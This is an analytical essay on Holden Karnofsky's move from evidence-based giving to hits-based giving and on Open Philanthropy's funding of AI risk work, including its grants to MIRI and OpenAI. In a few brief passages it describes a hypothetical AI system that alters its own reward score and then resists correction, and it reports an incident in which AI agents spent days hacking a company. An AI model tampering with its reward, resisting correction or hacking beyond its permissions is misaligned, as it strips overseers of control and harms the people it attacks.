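
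### Birth control in 2011 and 2016

Karnofsky used birth control as an example in both essays, to support seemingly opposite conclusions. In 2011 he used it to show the value of studying what researchers are good at studying. In 2016 he presented the pill as a risky bet on research that governments and other funders had neglected because it was so controversial.

Both descriptions can be accurate. When McCormick paid for the research, she had no strong evidence that it would succeed, but the scientists had good methods to test whether a pill prevented pregnancy. The same is true of the Green Revolution, since plant breeders can grow two kinds of wheat side by side and weigh the harvests.

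These two cases support funding an untested idea that someone can test, but they give much less support to work whose results nobody will be able to judge. Of his three examples, only the conservative legal movement comes close to being work of that kind, and the evidence for it is a historian's account of what the money achieved. Karnofsky went beyond what his best examples support when he included attempts to change policy, which in 2011 he would probably have placed among the programmes that need an evaluation but cannot have one.

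Open Philanthropy's later guidance is a little stricter on this point. Karnofsky left in April 2024, and in late 2025 the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, published a rewritten explanation, *Hits-Based Giving*. It keeps the example of the 500 and 5,000 deaths and still does not require strong evidence, but staff are not to fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. They also forecast each grant's chances and track how the forecasts turn out.

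### Feedback loops

Karnofsky explained the change himself in the September 2016 document, whose third part is about "feedback loops". He meant trying something, seeing how it goes, making small adjustments and trying again many times. In 2007 he thought that one person's reasoning was too unreliable to get far without this process. He knew that some people and organisations have an enormous effect, but believed they achieved it through trial and error, or through competition in which others copy whatever succeeds. Most charities seemed to him to lack useful feedback, and he hoped that GiveWell would supply some through measurement and public scrutiny. He suspected that ambitious foundations also achieved little for lack of feedback.

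Karnofsky changed his mind largely because of what he learned from history. He found more impressive successes by foundations than he expected, and many had turned out much as the funder planned. Outside philanthropy, he was struck by Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the US defence research agency DARPA, which made risky long-term investments with little competition or accountability. He also admired thinkers who made great progress by reasoning from few facts. His favourite was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts.

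While working at GiveWell, Karnofsky found that measuring what charities achieve was much harder than he had thought. On his old view, this should have made him more pessimistic about them. But when he visited charities at work, he saw fewer problems than he expected.

By GiveWell's standards this is thin evidence, and Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive". He had not kept good records of his historical reading. Bentham is famous partly because so many of his opinions later won acceptance, and Karnofsky did not compare him with forgotten reformers who reasoned just as boldly. The engineers at Bell Labs may have faced little competition, but they got very useful feedback from testing in the laboratory whether a device worked.

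Karnofsky still thought that feedback loops were very powerful and that much of the effective altruism community paid them too little attention, but he no longer thought they were necessary for doing much good.

### A reversal, or advice for different donors?

The two essays can be read as one view applied to different donors. Karnofsky had already treated individual donors as a separate case in 2011, and in 2016 he wrote that Open Philanthropy's work was mainly for major philanthropists. He still thought it "highly defensible" for people with little time to support GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy supported them too, and by December 2016 they had received about $96 million, or 62 percent, of the $154 million it had granted.

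But this reading does not fit the streetlight essay, which is about researchers and aid agencies. The World Bank and national governments are larger than any foundation, yet Karnofsky was content for them to put less effort into programmes that nobody could evaluate. In 2011 he named governments alongside major donors as the ones able to take big risks, which weakens a possible defence that governments, unlike foundations, must justify their spending to voters.

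Karnofsky also wrote that his views had changed "fairly dramatically". In 2007 he had doubted that ambitious foundations did much good at all. His advice to individual donors stayed almost the same, but he changed his mind about what a large funder can achieve without strong evidence.

### Learning from past hits

If past hits show that philanthropy's results vary widely, they could justify a wider prior than the one Karnofsky used in 2011. That wider prior could justify the bets that his earlier one ruled out.

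The sums make this plausible. At $2,000 for each death prevented, saving a billion lives would cost $2 trillion. Even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserved only one percent of the credit for the Green Revolution, it could have spent $20 billion on complete failures and still prevented as many deaths per dollar as the grants in Karnofsky's example.

But a funder needs to know how often such successes happen and whether anyone can pick them in advance. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), Karnofsky had reviewed a casebook of 100 notable foundation projects since 1900. He found some extremely impressive but complained that the book left out the failures. Without knowing how many there were, he wrote, nobody could get "a real sense of 'what's worked and what hasn't'" in philanthropy.

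In a footnote to the 2016 essay, Karnofsky granted that survivorship bias, or looking only at the winners, might affect his examples. He replied that the philanthropists he named would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent funders in their fields even before they made the gifts. That leaves few funders to choose from, but he could still have picked the successes from a large number of grants. A foundation as large as Rockefeller could have funded the Green Revolution along with hundreds of projects that disappointed.

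The dates in the casebook are a further reason for caution. The 14 cases that Karnofsky found most impressive included nine of the 22 from before 1950 (41 percent) but only five of the 78 later ones (6 percent). Older projects have had longer to show results, and the book may include only the best of them. But Karnofsky also suggested that the field had become more crowded. American governments spent 0.26 percent of national income on health in 1902 and 7.06 percent in 2009, so a foundation now has fewer obvious gaps to fill. If he was right, a prior based on McCormick and Rockefeller is too optimistic for a funder today.

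The 2025 rewrite of the page partly returns to Karnofsky's caution of 2011. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants when the estimates are very uncertain.

### Attempts to count the hits

In December 2016 Peter Wildeford, then Peter Hurford, proposed to settle the matter by counting. He found hits-based giving plausible, but he worried that a funder who chose poorly would in effect be giving at random, and that the average project might then do less good than the best global poverty programmes donors already knew about.

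In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Wildeford suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits and dividing the total by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, he would be "pretty convinced". He offered $1,500 to whoever answered the question to his satisfaction.

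By March 2017 Wildeford had a volunteer and a more detailed plan. It would compare five large aid funders that took big risks with five that relied on evidence, using four of each funder's ten largest grants. He and a colleague would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. Using only the largest grants was a flaw, because a hit can start with a small one. The project never reached the ranking stage. In August Wildeford reported that most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that existing records usually began after 2000.

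The closest thing to such a count concerns a different kind of funder. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund at the US government's aid agency, backed 41 innovations in its first two years, including water-treatment dispensers and cheap reading glasses. Duflo and Kremer (2023) reported that nine of the 41 had reached more than a million people. Researchers could put a dollar value on the benefits of five.

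| DIV's first two years | Result |
|---|---|
| Innovations funded | 41 |
| Reached more than a million people | 9 |
| Benefits valued in dollars | 5 |
| Value of those five by 2019 | $281 million |
| Return on the cost of all 41, including administration | 17 times |

The method deals with survivorship bias by comparing the benefits of a few successes with the cost of the whole portfolio. It counts everything else as worth nothing, so 17 times is a minimum unless some of the other projects did serious harm. The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* applies the same method to 38 of the fund's early investments. In both cases people were assessing their own work, since Duflo and Kremer helped to set up DIV and a similar French fund.

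The figures support Karnofsky's belief that a few successes can pay for a whole portfolio, but they don't support giving up on evidence, because DIV requires it. The fund starts with small grants for testing an idea, often in a randomised trial, and pays for expansion only after good results. According to the abstract of *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), the study behind the count, innovations that researchers had tested rigorously were more likely to spread. This may be partly because DIV reserves its larger grants for ideas that pass a test. Still, DIV found its hits among projects that a trial could assess, much as Karnofsky would have predicted in 2011.

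Coefficient Giving evidently likes the model. It gave DIV $45 million and, as Fortune (2026) reported, is now a main donor to the nonprofit that continues the fund's work outside government. Coefficient Giving's own page on hits-based giving lists successes such as campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists disappointments, including a push for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the government money it sought. Unlike the DIV study, the page does not compare the value of the successes with the cost of all the grants. That comparison may never be possible for some of them. Wildeford warned in 2016 that nobody may ever know the value of work to prevent human extinction.

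## How was work on AI risk funded without strong evidence, and what is known of the results?

In 2007 Karnofsky came across the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He heard it from people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2000. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

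Nine months before the streetlight essay, Karnofsky replied to a reader, Paul Crowley, who had asked how any charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that even slightly reduces the risk of extinction. Karnofsky agreed with the point as stated, but he doubted that any project he had heard of would reduce that risk. It bothered him that the arguments would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, or about the people asking for money. Projects with tangible results in the short or medium term seemed to him more accountable and more likely to succeed.

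Nick Beckstead answered him in the same comments. A single vote can be worth casting even though it has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With about 7 billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average. GiveWell's recent figure for its top charities is roughly $5,000 per life saved, so a donor could save as many people through them for $35,000. Beckstead's number therefore makes a strong case only for donors who also count the people who would live in the future. Karnofsky did value future generations, but he could not say that the institute's chance of success was above any threshold, however low.

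### The 2012 assessment

The institute came within GiveWell's scope once GiveWell Labs was open to any cause, but in May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) explained why he still would not recommend it. As he understood the institute's argument, a computer vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years, and nobody would be able to stop it from pursuing whatever goal its makers had given it. On this argument, someone had to work out beforehand how to give it a goal that suited humanity.

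Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had approved the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, carries out its own choice. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

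He also had doubts about the organisation. It had no impressive endorsements, and he thought withholding money would probably help its mission more than giving it would. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in writing. Muehlhauser later worked at Open Philanthropy.

Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument for the same reasons he rejected Pascal's Mugging, and noted that the institute's leaders seemed to reject it too. Although he turned down the institute, he called reducing extinction risk a fairly promising area and planned to investigate it.

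### What changed his mind

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explained that the missing endorsements had influenced him most. He had assumed that any topic so important would have experts, and that if they stayed silent, they had strong counter-arguments they weren't bothering to share.

After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the institute's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed the problem was real. Karnofsky did not see any AI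 researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, he had decided that the hidden counter-arguments did not exist and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward. What he learned suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Later events support this view. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cites the rise of AI agents that write software, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the company Hugging Face.

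Karnofsky had some evidence for his change of mind, since his clear expectation about the book had turned out wrong. He learned that experts had not refuted the risk, but he still did not know how large it was or whether a grant could reduce it. He also relied on his own opinion that the book's critics were unconvincing, and on friends for much of what he knew about the field.

Waiting for experts also had a downside. Readers commenting on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, argue over the eight years in which Karnofsky misjudged the subject. One points out that the institute spent about as long planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and on that view an earlier grant might have funded a bad plan.

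### The 2016 bet

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1 percent.

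He expected the results to be good on the whole. He was most concerned about misuse, for example by terrorists or authoritarian governments, and about accidents in which a powerful system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in any area of American policy he had considered that they more than made up for the 10 percent.

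The tenfold threshold applies here too, but the 10 percent covers only the first of several steps. Suppose, with figures invented for this report, that transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and then a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that $100 million of grants removes a thousandth of that danger. The grants lower the risk of extinction by 5 in a million. Among the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that is 37,000 lives saved on average, at about $2,700 each, which is close to the $2,000 in Karnofsky's example of hits-based giving. If the grants remove only a ten-thousandth of the danger, each life costs $27,000. Karnofsky gave a number for the chance that transformative AI arrives, but not for how much of the danger the grants would remove, which is the step that depends on the funder.

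Karnofsky had better evidence that the cause was neglected. A few organisations worked on the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism, and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk had paid for most of one large grant programme but was now concentrating on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

His biggest reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He had also assumed that by the time it arrived, researchers would be using methods so different that today's work would not apply. That worry was weaker if the technology might come within 20 years. Researchers had also persuaded him that there were already useful problems to work on. For example, a system that learns to maximise a score might find a way to alter the score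 itself, and then try to stop anyone from correcting it. Even if the early research produced nothing useful, grants could pay for people and institutions that would be ready later.

Karnofsky thought a funder of work on AI risk could easily do harm. Publicity about the risks had already produced inaccurate reporting, which might lead to premature regulation. So Open Philanthropy's first bet was mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and Karnofsky promised a formal review after about a year.

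Open Philanthropy eventually funded the charity Karnofsky had turned down, which had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It announced $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about the odds in 2010, was the grant's investigator.

### The OpenAI grant

By March 2017, Open Philanthropy had already recommended a much larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory founded in 2015 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

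Staff expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. They thought that if transformative AI came early, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and wanted to be well placed to react. Karnofsky intended to visit about once a week and press for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

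Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI was one of the two laboratories most worth getting close to. Part of that judgement may therefore have come from people who worked there, a problem that disclosure did not remove.

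Critics later argued that the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI, leaving the world less time to prepare. Each year's instalment of $10 million was nearly a third of the roughly $32 million that OpenAI spent in 2017. The grant may also have encouraged people who worried about the risks to take jobs there, including jobs that made the systems more capable. Open Philanthropy did not discuss this danger in its published reasoning, and it thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership.

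Karnofsky responded in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He conceded that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time. But he disputed that OpenAI had done more harm than good, and thought it cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions. Other defenders argue that OpenAI had plenty of backers and would have raised money sooner without the grant.

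The influence did not last. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Some defenders believe it did but say confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Outsiders know the size of the grant and how Karnofsky's board seat ended, but not what he achieved on the board.

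### The forecast ten years on

Karnofsky's 20 years run until 2036. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, now think that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which would surely count as transformative.

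Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 percent in their most aggressive model. A forecast that changes this quickly may change again, but transformative AI could arrive eight years later than forecast and still fall within Karnofsky's window.

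No outcome can strictly refute a claim that something has at least a 10 percent chance, but the claim can still do better or worse than a rival forecast. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance will have assigned ten times as much probability to what happened as someone who gave it 1 percent. On present evidence, Karnofsky's figure looks too low, if anything.

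Karnofsky could be right about the date and still have funded work that made no difference. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If they are right, the problem Karnofsky chose in 2016 is urgent and still unsolved after ten years of grants, though it might be worse without the grants.

### What the money has bought

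Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has responded by spending far more. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its investigator, and staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that moving money is not the goal and treats the sums as a "proxy" for how many exciting opportunities it is finding. This proxy reflects what Coefficient Giving finds exciting and doesn't measure how far the risk has fallen.

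Its total spending is less certain. Coefficient Giving reported over $5 billion in grants since 2014 on its home page in June 2026, and over $8 billion on its press page in November. The first figure was probably out of date, since $3 billion in five months would be about three times what it gave in all of 2025, its biggest year until then.

The press page also gives GiveWell's estimate that grants for proven health programmes, such as bed nets and vitamin A, have saved over 100,000 lives, mostly of children under five. It has no comparable estimate for AI. GiveWell can estimate the lives saved by bed nets by combining the number of nets with their effect on deaths in trials. A similar estimate for AI would require knowing how likely a catastrophe was with and without the grants. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff similarly argue that funders across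 the field get little useful feedback on which strategies work, because some of the dangers may only appear in the future.

Funders can point to intermediate progress. *lukeprog's quick takes*, by Muehlhauser, lists government AI safety institutes, a draft European code of practice, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical research. He credits dozens of people who worked on these for years, mostly behind the scenes. Outsiders can check that these changes happened. But Muehlhauser was describing a field that his employer funds, and he did not estimate how much any of these changes had reduced the risk or how many would have happened anyway.

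Even in AI risk, much of the money has gone to things that people can measure. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) counted $28 million for technical AI safety in Open Philanthropy's grant database that year, as of October. About 68 percent of it was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave.

Two months later, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opened *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about the drunk and his lost keys, applying it to his own field. He wrote that his hope of the field settling on a sound approach was "basically dead". He thinks most alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on and find reasons to avoid the hard ones that matter. Other researchers replied that nobody can yet tell which work will matter. Early language models that wrote amusing stories about unicorns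 did not look like a step towards general AI either, and attempts to understand how AI systems work internally may be at a similar stage. Wentworth's claim is also difficult to test, because he can attribute any defence of easy work to avoidance. But Karnofsky's reply to the joke, that there are many keys to find, is weaker here if, as Wentworth believes, safety depends on a few hard problems that easier work will not solve.

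GiveWell still gives where it can estimate results, on a much larger scale than in 2011. GiveWell (2025) reported raising $415 million and directing $397 million in its previous reporting year. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and expected this to be a little over 10 percent of its giving. That is a much smaller share than GiveWell's top charities had received by the end of 2016.

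GiveWell has also moved some way towards less proven work. In Coefficient Giving's (2025) collection of staff members' personal donations, several people chose GiveWell's All Grants Fund over its Top Charities Fund. One liked its mix of established charities and "more speculative, high-upside opportunities", and another believed in a hits-based approach. GiveWell still compares what it funds with a cost-effectiveness threshold, which was eight times its benchmark in November 2025.
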